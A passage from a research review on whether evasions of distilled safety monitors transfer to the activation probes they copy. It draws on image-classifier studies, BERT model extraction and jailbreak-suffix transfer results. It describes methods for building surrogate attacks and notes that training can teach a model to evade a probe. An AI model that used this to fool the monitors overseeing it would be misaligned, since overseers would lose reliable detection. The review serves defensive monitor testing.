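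Demontis and colleagues tested these factors directly, though their experiments are now dated and used small models and simple tasks. In one experiment, classifiers distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each surrogate from a different 5,900, with no access to the target's answers, so the surrogates correspond to independent students. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer transferred attacks came to being as effective as direct ones. The researchers also trained each kind of model with strong and weak regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions. Strongly regularised models had shorter gradients and were harder to fool directly. They were also better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data.

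The second evasion experiment is closer to text because its inputs were lists of yes-or-no features of Android apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but remove none, so that the malware kept working. The main findings held, except that random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were much harder to fool. They had been easy to fool on digits, where the attack changed nearly every pixel a little, but the few features added to malware seldom affected enough of the trees. Transfer between the same kinds of models can therefore depend on which edits the task allows.

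### Why a simple student can be a good surrogate

Research on images suggests that a student can be a good guide to its teacher's weaknesses, even though it is usually smaller and less accurate. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved copies of a surrogate during training and attacked each of them. In a ten-class photograph task, an attack on the fully trained surrogate cut the accuracy of a separately trained network, GoogLeNet, to 26.6%. The same attack on a less trained copy cut it to 5.6%. Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to a less curved loss with fewer local optima where an attack can get stuck. The advantage was smaller on the larger ImageNet collection, and with one of the five surrogates, the less trained copy did slightly worse against three of the five targets.

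Transfer depends on how similar the surrogate's gradients are to the target's, as well as on how smooth the surrogate is. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied surrogates that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. Small alterations produced better surrogates than ordinary training, but large ones produced worse surrogates. As the alterations grew, the models kept getting smoother, but their gradients became less similar to the target's. This partly conflicts with the earlier advice to prefer strongly regularised surrogates. Zhang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which weakens as √(2 − 2S) grows, where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients anywhere in the data. Because a single input can determine S, the bound may not be informative about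 typical inputs.

It is hard to predict from this how distillation changes a monitor's value as a surrogate. A student that learns from soft scores may well end up smoother than one that learns from labels. Label smoothing, which replaces fully confident labels with slightly less confident ones, made Zhang and colleagues' models smoother on both their datasets, but transfer got worse. Unlike smoothed labels, a teacher's soft scores carry information about that particular teacher, so they might improve alignment where label smoothing harmed it.

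A smooth surrogate can be more useful to an attacker than the target's own gradient. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, attacks built on a surrogate did more damage than attacks built on the target. They note that other researchers had seen the same with evasion. A long search can do better on a smooth surrogate because it avoids points where a search on the target would get stuck. The first-order formula doesn't capture this advantage, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. A teacher that withstands direct gradient attacks may therefore still be open to inputs found on its student, so a provider has to test against both kinds of attack.

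### Shared fragile features

Gradient alignment predicts transfer but doesn't explain why separately trained models should be aligned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the data causes it. They define a feature as any function of the input, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. Some useful features are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards a model for using fragile features as much as any others. Two models that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile features, and a change that reverses those features will mislead both.

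To test this, they altered images slightly so that a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then labeled each image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabeled throughout. New models trained on it still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the small changes must have contained patterns that help predict the class.

For a monitor, a fragile feature might be a writing style that is common in harmless requests and rare in harmful ones. A teacher and an independently trained student could both learn it from the data. Distillation gives the student another way to learn it, because a teacher that uses the feature will give lower scores to requests written in that style. Distillation should therefore increase the overlap between the two models most for fragile features that the teacher uses, that appear in the distillation data, and that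 the student can detect.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can change an image so that it fools one network while ten others trained for the same task still classify it correctly. Under one limit on the size of the change, a standard attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time and a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time but the new network only 0.8% of the time. Under a second limit, the standard attack fooled the new network 82.5% of the time and Nakkiran's attack 1.7%. Models trained on images from Nakkiran's attack, with the wrong labels, failed to learn the original task. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that some attacks transfer between networks and others do not, and argued that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

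So the transfer rate between two fixed models can be above 80% or below 2%, depending on which failures the search finds. A low rate from one kind of search would be weak evidence that a student and teacher share few failures.

More recent work tries to explain fragility by how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading off feature j gives

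aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

If a feature unrelated to harm has a strength of 5 and its direction has a dot product of −0.2 with the harmfulness direction, it would lower the harmfulness reading by 1. Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can look for combinations of features that ordinary inputs never produce.

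Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in very small networks whose features they could control. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the features came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features were correlated, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. They proved that two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same optimal attacks. When the networks had enough dimensions for every feature, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

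Image classifiers trained from different starts also developed similar patterns of interference, and attacks on them had the structure the theory predicts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) had already found in toy models that changing superposition changes robustness, and that changing robustness changes superposition. It could show only the latter in a real image network, because it had no way to control the network's superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the earlier one. In a synthetic dataset with known fragile features, adversarial training removed exactly those features. Stevinson and colleagues stress that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but may not be the main cause in every model. A text-only student much smaller than the teacher's language model might also have to pack its features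 differently, in which case this theory would predict less transfer.

### What the theory leaves open for text

A gradient describes the effect of small changes. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be replaced by another word, whose internal vector in the model may be far from the original's. *ADAPT* (2026) states the assumption behind gradient methods for text, that a token's gradient predicts the effect of swapping that token in. In practice, the prediction is good enough only to suggest candidates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which measures how input changes spread through language models, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements and then measures the effect of each one directly.

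The cosine between the student's and teacher's gradients may be undefined for monitors that read text. If the two models split text into different tokens, or represent tokens with vectors of different dimensions, their gradients belong to different spaces. An experimenter could instead apply the same large set of edits to a text, record how much each edit changes each monitor's score, and correlate the two lists. This measures alignment over the edits an attacker can make, though nobody has shown that it predicts transfer between monitors.

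*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about what predicts transfer in attacks on language models' refusals. The study used nonsense strings that make a model comply when added after a harmful request, with 10,000 strings for each of four models. Its main measure was the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Strings transferred more often to requests that had a small component along this direction before the string was added, and strings that pushed the activations further away from it transferred better. These two quantities resemble the distance to the threshold and the size of the step in the first-order account. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether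 a string that worked on one also worked on the other. Strings found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama 3.2.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open-weight models on 10,329 attack prompts. They called two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their activations. Among the most similar pairs, an attack's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary.

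Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate the replies of models from other families to harmless requests. In all three pairs, attacks on the imitator became more likely to work on the original, and in the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The imitators were trained on none of the originals' replies to harmful requests, so the shared weaknesses came from imitating ordinary behaviour. Distilling within a family of models hardly changed their similarity, probably because they were already so alike. All these students learned from whole replies, which carry far more information about a model than the single score a monitor gives. The paper also cites a proof that repeated distillation yields transferable attacks after finitely many queries to a classifier, but that guarantee doesn't cover a student distilled only once from a probe.

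## What experiments on teachers and students found in each direction

As of early December 2026, no one has published an experiment that attacks a distilled activation monitor and tries the same inputs on its teacher, or the reverse. Tsatsos measured whether probes stay accurate on related language models but did not test evasion. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a small separate classifier resisted attacks much better together than either did alone, but neither was distilled from the other. The evidence on teachers and students comes from ordinary classifiers, mostly of images.

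### Attacking the teacher and testing the student

In the most careful experiment, from *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues started with 5,000 random test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered each image in five small steps along the teacher's gradient, which changed the teacher's answer about 85% of the time. They then showed only the images that had fooled the teacher to distilled students and to an independent student of the same design.

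The experiments used three distillation methods. The first trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities, which is closest to how a distilled monitor learns. The second trains it to match the activations at one of the teacher's layers, usually near the middle. The third, a contrastive method, pulls the student's internal representation of an image towards the teacher's representation of the same image and away from the teacher's representations of other images.

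The table shows how often the teacher's images also fooled each student. ViT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the other networks are convolutional, an older type built for images. The last three pairs classified smaller photographs into 100 classes.

| Teacher → student | Independent | Matches outputs | Matches a layer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
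| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 → ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT → ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| WRN-40-2 → ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| VGG13 → VGG8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| ResNet50 → MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

Distillation raised the transfer rate for every pair of convolutional networks, by about 7 to 17 percentage points for students trained to match the teacher's outputs. But most of the transfer also occurred without distillation. ResNet50's images fooled the output-matching ResNet18 52% of the time and a ResNet18 that had learned nothing from ResNet50 44% of the time.

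Ojha and colleagues also attacked the VGG11 group with images made against an unrelated network, to test whether distilled students are simply easier to fool. These images fooled the independent student 69.0% of the time and the distilled students 70.5% to 70.7%, so a gap of 7 to 17 points shrank to less than 2. They ran this check on only one pair. They also picked distilled ResNet18 students that were no more accurate than the independent one. Images made against ResNet50 still fooled the distilled students more often, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result.

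Measuring agreement on ordinary images would have largely missed the weakness that the student inherited from its teacher. On unaltered photographs, a ResNet18 trained on VGG19's outputs agreed with VGG19 77.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for an independent ResNet18. Distillation raised the transfer rate much more, from 36% to 43%. On silhouettes, which neither network had trained on, it raised agreement from 13% to 31%, although the two training runs differed a lot. A provider who compared a distilled monitor with an independent one only on everyday traffic could easily conclude that distillation had barely changed what the monitor misses.

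There was no clear effect when the transformer taught a convolutional network. In a related test with another transformer as the teacher, the student became more accurate, but its internal representations came no closer to the teacher's except near the output. So a student can learn something useful from a teacher's scores without picking up the teacher's weaknesses. The same may be true of a text-only copy of a probe, though the reason would be its different input more than its type of network.

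### Why a student inherits weaknesses nobody showed it

None of the students in these experiments trained on the altered images. Ojha and colleagues explain the inheritance with a simple case in which teacher and student are both linear classifiers with m input numbers. A label reveals only which side of the boundary an example is on, and many different boundaries put every training example on the correct side. The teacher's logit z reveals much more, because it gives the student an equation to satisfy:

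w · x + b = z

The unknowns are the m weights in w and the constant b. With m + 1 examples, none of them redundant, the only solution to the equations is the teacher itself. By this reasoning, 4,097 logits would be enough to recover a linear probe on a layer of width 4,096, and any input that evaded the probe would evade the copy. However, the student would need the same activations as the probe, so it would not reduce the computation spent running the full model.

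In larger networks the copying is only partial, but it extends beyond the distillation data. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on grey and coloured digits and distilled it using only grey digits. They measured how much the student's and teacher's class assignments overlapped across slices of the space of coloured digits. The overlap was 0.42 for an independent student and 0.67 for one trained to match the teacher's outputs, where 1 means complete agreement.

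Students can also inherit ordinary blind spots. In a test of classifying gender from photographs of faces, the teacher's training data left out one racial group, while the student's data included 2,000 images of that group. Trained without the teacher, the student did about equally well on every group. Distillation made it more accurate overall, but less so on the group missing from the teacher's data. Similarly, if a monitor's teacher was not trained on some kind of harmful request, adding examples of it to the student's data may not fully fix the blind spot when the student also learns the teacher's scores for those examples.

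How much of a teacher's weakness a student inherits seems to depend on what the student copies. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (Sarfraz, Arani and Zonooz, 2020) compared nine distillation methods, counting transfer only on images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack. Students that copied the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image its activations are concentrated, shared far more of its weaknesses than any others. Students trained to match the teacher near its decision boundary came second, followed by students that copied the relationships between images. Students that copied only outputs shared among the fewest weaknesses. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that copying outputs may have made those students harder to fool in general.

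The results in the table mostly agree with this ranking, since the output-matching student had the lowest rate of the three distilled students in five of the seven pairs. Matching a layer did much better in the table than in the 2020 comparison, possibly because the 2020 layer-matching students used the teacher's layer only as a starting point and finished by copying outputs. A monitor that learns one score per text has less to copy than any of these students, so it probably inherits less than the average distilled image classifier.

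### Attacking the student and testing the teacher

If an attacker searches against the distilled monitor, the relevant rate is how often inputs that fool the student also fool the teacher. The closest evidence for text comes from He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* They used classifiers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, to sort reviews by sentiment and other texts by topic. They trained copies on the classifiers' answers, then searched for misspelled texts that the copies would misclassify. The original classifiers also misclassified between 35.5% and 64.9% of these texts, depending on the dataset. When the copies were trained on five times as many answers, the rates ranged from 43.3% to 76.5%, although on one dataset the extra answers made no real difference.

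These rates probably overstate transfer, because they include any mistakes the original would have made without the misspellings. On one set of reviews, the original misclassified about 14.5% of ordinary texts, which could account for a good part of its 48.6% rate. The study also has no independent student. He and colleagues compared their search, which followed the copy's gradients, with three attacks that used only the copy's outputs. Those attacks transferred less on every dataset, but they also altered the texts differently.

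A more useful comparison varied what the copies learned from. When they learned from only the original's chosen class instead of its probabilities, transfer fell by 8 to 15 points on all four datasets, while the copies' accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Softening the probabilities raised transfer on all four, though by less than 2 points on two of them. A teacher's probabilities therefore seem to contain information about its weaknesses that its chosen classes alone do not.

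Transfer also depended on the copy's size. On a news dataset, transfer to an original classifier that used the large version of BERT was 59.3% when the copy also used the large version, and 42.7% when the copy was smaller. The lower figure is the better guide for distilled monitors because they are nearly always smaller than their teachers.

As described earlier, Angell and colleagues found that attacks transferred more after they distilled one chat model from another. They also found this extra transfer when they searched for new attacks against the student.

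### A theorem that guarantees transfer

Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, proved that a search against a student must eventually find an image that also fools its teacher, provided the student keeps learning during the search. Whenever an image fools the student but not the teacher, the attacker adds it to the student's training data with the teacher's scores and trains the student again.

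The proof relies on the search running out of new places to look. Every altered image has to stay within a fixed distance of the original image, so an endless series of failures would have to bunch together somewhere. Eventually a new image would land very close to an old one. The student has already learned the teacher's scores on the old image, and the theorem assumes that it matches them to within ε/4. It also assumes that the difference between the two networks changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the new image is less than ε/(4β) from the old one, then

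gap at new image ≤ gap at old image + β × distance < ε/4 + ε/4 = ε/2

If the student prefers its wrong answer by more than ε, the small gap between student and teacher cannot change which answer comes first, so the teacher gives the same wrong answer. This is the margin argument from the previous section, with retraining used to close the gap on the inputs the search visits.

Some of the assumptions are hard to meet. Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match their teachers even on the data used for distillation, though matching is easier when that data is a few dozen images. The limit β has to hold for every student in the series, but fitting a network to many closely spaced points could make its scores steeper each time. The student's margin also has to stay above ε, which fails if the search stops as soon as the student's answer changes.

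The theorem's most important assumption is that the search always finds an image that fools the current student. If no small change could fool the teacher, none could fool a student that matched it closely enough, and the search would fail. The theorem therefore shows that small changes can fool the teacher if they can still fool the student however closely it matches the teacher, not that every teacher can be fooled.

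"Eventually" can also mean after a very long time. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. For images of this size, the geometry alone would allow at least 2^3,072 failures, a number with 925 digits, before a new image had to land within half the permitted distance of an old one.

The measured attacks were far quicker. Lukyanov and colleagues used a small student to attack a ResNet50 teacher. Excluding failed runs, they needed an average of about 33 queries to the teacher to find a first success on a ten-class task, and 24 on a 100-class task. Of the images they tried on the teacher, 66% to 74% fooled it on the first task and 84% to 90% on the second.

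Retraining seems to have contributed little to this. On the ten-class task, the transfer rate was 66% when the student had learned from 10 of the teacher's answers, 68% after 100 and 72% after 190. A student trained on 10 answers is a very rough copy, so the high starting rate is probably due more to how easily the teacher was fooled than to distillation. The teacher's ordinary accuracy was only 82% on the first task and 47% on the second, and the weaker teacher had the higher transfer rates. Without an independently trained student for comparison, we can't tell how much distillation added.

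The theorem does not cover deployed monitors, because they usually stay fixed between updates and outsiders never see the teacher's scores. The theorem would become more relevant if a provider regularly retrained the student on inputs that had evaded it, labeled with the teacher's scores. This would remove many of the student's own errors, and a growing share of the remaining evasions would also work on the teacher.

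### Students with several teachers

Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, trained small students on two large teachers and tested the attacks on GoogLeNet, which was not one of the teachers. The experiment therefore measures how well a student stands in for image classifiers in general. With a strong attack, images made against the better student fooled GoogLeNet 95% of the time. The rates were 93% and 91% for images made against each teacher separately, and 96% for images made against both together.

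These rates are all so close to the maximum that we can learn little about distillation from them. Pradhan and colleagues allowed a typical change of about 25 steps per pixel on a scale of 255, while Wang and colleagues' strict test allowed at most 4. A change of about 25 steps may fool almost any classifier. There was also no student trained only on labels for comparison.

With a weaker, one-step attack, the student did better than either teacher, at 78% compared with 69% and 67%. Pradhan and colleagues examined one image in detail to find out why. Close to the image, the student's decision boundary nearly matched GoogLeNet's and that of the two teachers combined. Farther out, the student's boundary enclosed only a small area around the image, while the teachers' boundaries enclosed large, irregular regions that the student had not learned. If monitors behave the same way, an evasion that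 needs only a few changes to a text will transfer more often than one that needs a complete rewrite. A single picture of a cat is weak evidence for this, but a provider could test it by recording how far each evasion is from the original text.

Even a close copy can have weaknesses of its own. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers that had been compressed to run on small devices, either by removing connections or by storing numbers less precisely. The compressed versions were about as accurate as the originals, but an attack designed to exploit the remaining differences could fool them while the originals still gave the correct answer. An ordinary search against the copy doesn't specifically target such inputs, so it will tend to find shared weaknesses more often. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) describes earlier work in which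 attacks transferred between compressed and uncompressed models, at rates that depended heavily on the model, the compression method and the attack.

### Why the two directions give different rates

None of these experiments measured both directions on the same teacher-student pair with an independent student for comparison. The 52% from ResNet50 to its student and the 66% to 74% in the mimic attack don't show that transfer is stronger from student to teacher, because the tasks, the size of the changes and the rules for counting success all differ.

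There are good reasons to expect unequal rates even in a matched experiment. On any one set of harmful inputs, the two rates share the same overlap but divide it by different totals:

P(teacher misses | student misses) / P(student misses | teacher misses) = m_T / m_S

where m_T and m_S are again the shares of inputs that each monitor misses. If the student misses three times as many inputs as the teacher, the rate from student to teacher is exactly a third of the rate in the other direction, however closely their weaknesses match. With two separate searches this equation no longer holds, since each search produces its own inputs, but a fragile target still catches less of whatever it receives.

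For example, suppose both monitors give a harmful text a logit of 1 and flag any text with a logit above 0. The student is fragile, with a gradient of length 10, while the teacher's gradient has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5. A step of 0.4 along the teacher's gradient lowers the teacher's logit by 1.2 and the student's by 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 = 2, so the text evades both. A step of 0.4 along the student's gradient lowers the student's logit by 4 but the teacher's by only 0.6, so the teacher still flags the text. In this example, evasion transfers from the teacher to the student but not from the student to the teacher, even though the cosine is the same in both directions.

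The results in the table depend on both the target and the source. VGG19's images fooled an independent VGG11 62% of the time but an independent ResNet18 only 36% of the time. ResNet50's images fooled ResNet18 44% of the time, and ViT's images fooled it 22% of the time. None of these figures involves distillation, and the differences between them are larger than most of the gains from distillation.

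The teacher's behaviour can change the transfer rate even more. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) found that between 15% and 98% of attacks on a student shifted its teacher's output in a similar way, depending on the teacher. Two teachers resisted direct attacks about equally well, at 63% and 64%, but had transfer rates of 15% and 68%. So a provider can't infer the transfer rate from the teacher's robustness score.

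Evading a stronger target may also require fooling the first model by a larger margin. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) took images made to fool an ordinary network and tested them on a second network trained with defensive distillation, an early method that used softened scores to make networks harder to fool. All the images fooled the second network once the first network scored the wrong answer above the others by a margin of 40. When the second network had ordinary training, a margin of 20 was enough.

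The search for evasions can favour transfer from student to teacher. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models tend to be better surrogates, so evasions found on a small, smooth student are more likely to reflect weaknesses that other models share. Evading the student might therefore be evidence that an input also evades the teacher, even if the teacher is much stronger. Whether this outweighs the teacher's greater resistance depends on the pair, so a provider has to measure transfer in both directions.

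### How far the results apply to text monitors

The image experiments are weak evidence about text monitors, even apart from the difference between changing pixels and changing words. A distilled monitor learns less about its teacher than the image students did, because it is trained on one score per text rather than up to 1,000 class probabilities per image. The attacker also has fewer ways to succeed. An attack on an image classifier works if it moves the answer to any of hundreds of wrong classes, but an attack on a monitor has to push the score below the threshold while keeping the text harmful.

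The image studies also didn't attack the most relevant type of pair, a transformer distilled into another transformer. Most monitors for language models use transformers, but the only transformer attacked in Ojha and colleagues' experiments was the teacher of a convolutional network. They also distilled a large transformer into a small one, which raised agreement on unfamiliar sketches from 51% to 57%, but they didn't attack that pair. The BERT experiments used transformers as both teacher and student and found substantial transfer rates, but they tested only one direction, on texts that had to keep their sentiment or topic after a few misspellings. An attacker can change far more than the spelling of a harmful request and still get what they want.

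## When the two monitors read different things

Rewording a harmful request changes what every monitor receives, but changing the activations inside one model affects only the monitors that read that model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this difference largely determines whether an attack transfers between models. They say changes to inputs can transfer, but changes to activations usually can't unless the two models store information in nearly the same coordinates.

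A student that copies its teacher's scores very closely could therefore share nearly all the evasions a user can produce by rewording, but none of those that training produces inside the teacher's model.

### Two networks with identical scores

The proof compares two networks that give the same score to every input but represent the inputs differently. The first computes an activation vector φ(x) from an input x and scores it with weights w, as a linear probe does:

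f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network has the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Here Q is any invertible matrix, Q⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes it, and Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped. The new weights exactly compensate for the new coordinates:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

If an attacker rewrites x as x′, the same equation gives f̃(x′) = f(x′), so an input that evades one network always evades the other. This is the earlier margin proof with ε = 0.

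Now suppose the input stays the same and something adds a vector δ to the activations. The first network's score changes by w · δ. Adding the same vector to the second network's activations changes its score by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · Qδ

The two changes are equal only if w · Qδ = w · δ. Agreement on every possible input doesn't make this true.

For example, suppose the first network has weights (1, 0) and activation (2, 1), which give a score of 2. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, so its activation is (1, 2), its weights are (0, 1) and its score is also 2. A rewording that changes the first activation to (0.5, 1) changes the second to (1, 0.5), and both scores fall to 0.5. But adding (−1.5, 0) directly to the activations gives (0.5, 1) in the first network and (−0.5, 2) in the second, so the first score falls to 0.5 while the second stays at 2.

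For a given length, the change that lowers the first network's score most points directly against w. If Q is a rotation, the share of this effect that carries over to the second network is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Gupta and colleagues work out how large this share is when the rotation is random. It is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time a change that lowers the first score raises the second. In H dimensions its average size is about

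√(2 / (πH))

or 1.2% for H = 4,096. Large values are extremely rare, because the chance that the share reaches t in either direction is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2). At this width, fewer than three random rotations in a billion would carry over even 10% of the effect. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with H, but by their own formula it falls only with the square root. It is the chance of strong transfer that falls exponentially.

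The proof assumes that the two monitors agree perfectly on inputs and that their activations are not aligned at all. In practice, a student only approximates its teacher's scores, and related models may well share much of their geometry, so both assumptions need testing.

### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, each about 95% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten classes. They then searched for a single pattern that would make a classifier assign 20 images of one class to another. Patterns added to the pixels worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less well. Patterns added to the activations worked on their own classifier but rarely on any other. Some patterns did carry over at the first layer they tested, perhaps because the networks had not yet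 diverged much at that depth. Allowing larger changes made the attacks work better on the classifiers they were made for, but not transfer better to others.

For language models, they used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that enter a model in place of words. They compared eight models in three groups, with models of the same width in each group so that the vectors would fit. Soft prompts that made one model comply with harmful requests had almost no effect on the others in its group. Success on the original model also varied a lot between repeated runs, which makes the comparison less precise. Earlier researchers, however, had found attacks in ordinary text that transferred between language models.

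The exception was a group of models with a common origin. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, and many worked as well on the new model as on the original. For the same text, the activations of any two of the 13 had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

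They also compared the models using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between texts in one model match those in the other. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change CKA, so two models can have a high CKA and still use unrelated coordinates. A high CKA is therefore poor evidence that an activation change will carry over from one model to the other.

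The boundary between inputs and activations is less clear than the proof suggests. Images are inputs to any model that accepts them, yet two earlier studies failed to find image attacks that transferred between such models. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adapter, a component that converts each image into vectors for the language model. Because each model's adapter does this differently, an image behaves more like a change to the activations. Text attacks on the same kind of model did transfer, though success on new models ranged from 0% to 100%.

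This explanation is plausible, but it makes transfer depend on whether two models process an input alike, which we can't always tell in advance. A student and a teacher that split words into different tokens might process an oddly written text differently. Sharing some components doesn't guarantee transfer either. Wang and colleagues found only weak transfer from CLIP, an ordinary image encoder, to encoders trained to resist attacks, even when the components after the encoder were the same.

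### What a user can change and what training can change

A user of a deployed model can change only the input, which the student receives too. The proof's guarantee that evasion carries over therefore holds only if the student is a perfect copy of the teacher. For a real student, the transfer rate depends on how closely its scores follow the teacher's on the reworded texts.

A text-only student may have trouble matching the probe because it has to recover from the words what the probe gets from the activations. Tsatsos compared probes with simple classifiers that used only the text and learned from the same few hundred labeled prompts. On XSTest, where harmless prompts contain alarming words, the best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, it reached 0.640, against 0.669 to 0.840. A distilled language model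 would presumably do much better than a classifier that counts short sequences of letters. But wherever the probe uses information that the student cannot recover, a rewording can fool the student without fooling the probe.

When a probe's score is part of a model's training, the model can learn representation evasion, which lowers the probe's score on a text without changing the words. This does not carry over to a student that reads only the text, because the student will still flag any text it flagged before. Training can help the model evade the student only if it also changes what the model writes.

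The same holds for a student that runs a small language model and probes its activations. The small model computes its own activations from the text, so training the large model does not change them. Even if someone trained both models against their probes, the two changes would be separate. The models usually have different widths, so a vector from one could not be added to the other.

A probe that a provider moves from a base model to a distilled language model is more exposed. The provider applies the same weights w to both models, so adding δ to the activations of both changes both logits by w · δ. But the same change must occur in both models. Training the base model after distillation would not affect the distilled model. If the base model's activations shift before a developer fine-tunes it into a successor, however, the successor may inherit the shift.

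Two probes on the same layer of the same model receive the same change in activations. How much each probe's score falls depends on the angle between that change and the probe's weights.

### How closely related models align

The proof's formula helps interpret Tsatsos's measurements. Fine-tuning rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.82 to 0.86. A random rotation would typically give a cosine of about 0.01. A change along the base model's direction would therefore keep more than 80% of its effect along the successor's direction, if the same change occurred in both models.

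Tsatsos also trained a new probe on each distilled model and compared its weights with those of the base model's probe. The cosine similarities were between 0.67 and 0.77. These probably understate the agreement, because two probes can have different weights even when the models represent harmfulness in the same direction.

Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than average. These rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. This is slightly better than the angle alone would predict, possibly because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights.

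Chat models made from the same bases gave similar results, with rotations of 17 to 34 degrees and AUROC changes of −0.006 to +0.027. On the OR-Bench prompts, the distilled models' AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.042.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged, covering 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the type. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights (LoRA) lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantized. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models had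 an AUROC below 0.70, compared with none after quantization alone.

How often large drops occurred also depended heavily on the property being probed. Large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that separates requests a model should refuse from ones that only sound harmful.

These results are hard to reconcile with Tsatsos's, because fine-tuning on 800,000 examples seems a much heavier change than adding a small set of weights. The most stable of Duan's four probes used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos, so the choice of property might explain some of the difference. But Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, and their ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.08 to 0.10 after light fine-tuning on refusals. The choice of layer doesn't explain the difference well either,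 because the largest loss Tsatsos found at any layer, with a simpler kind of probe, was 0.03.

The choice of token may matter more. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, while Duan used only the final token of a prompt in chat format. No one has tested this explanation, and the fine-tuning data also differed. For now, a provider should not assume that a probe will still work after an update just because the new model is closely related to the old one.

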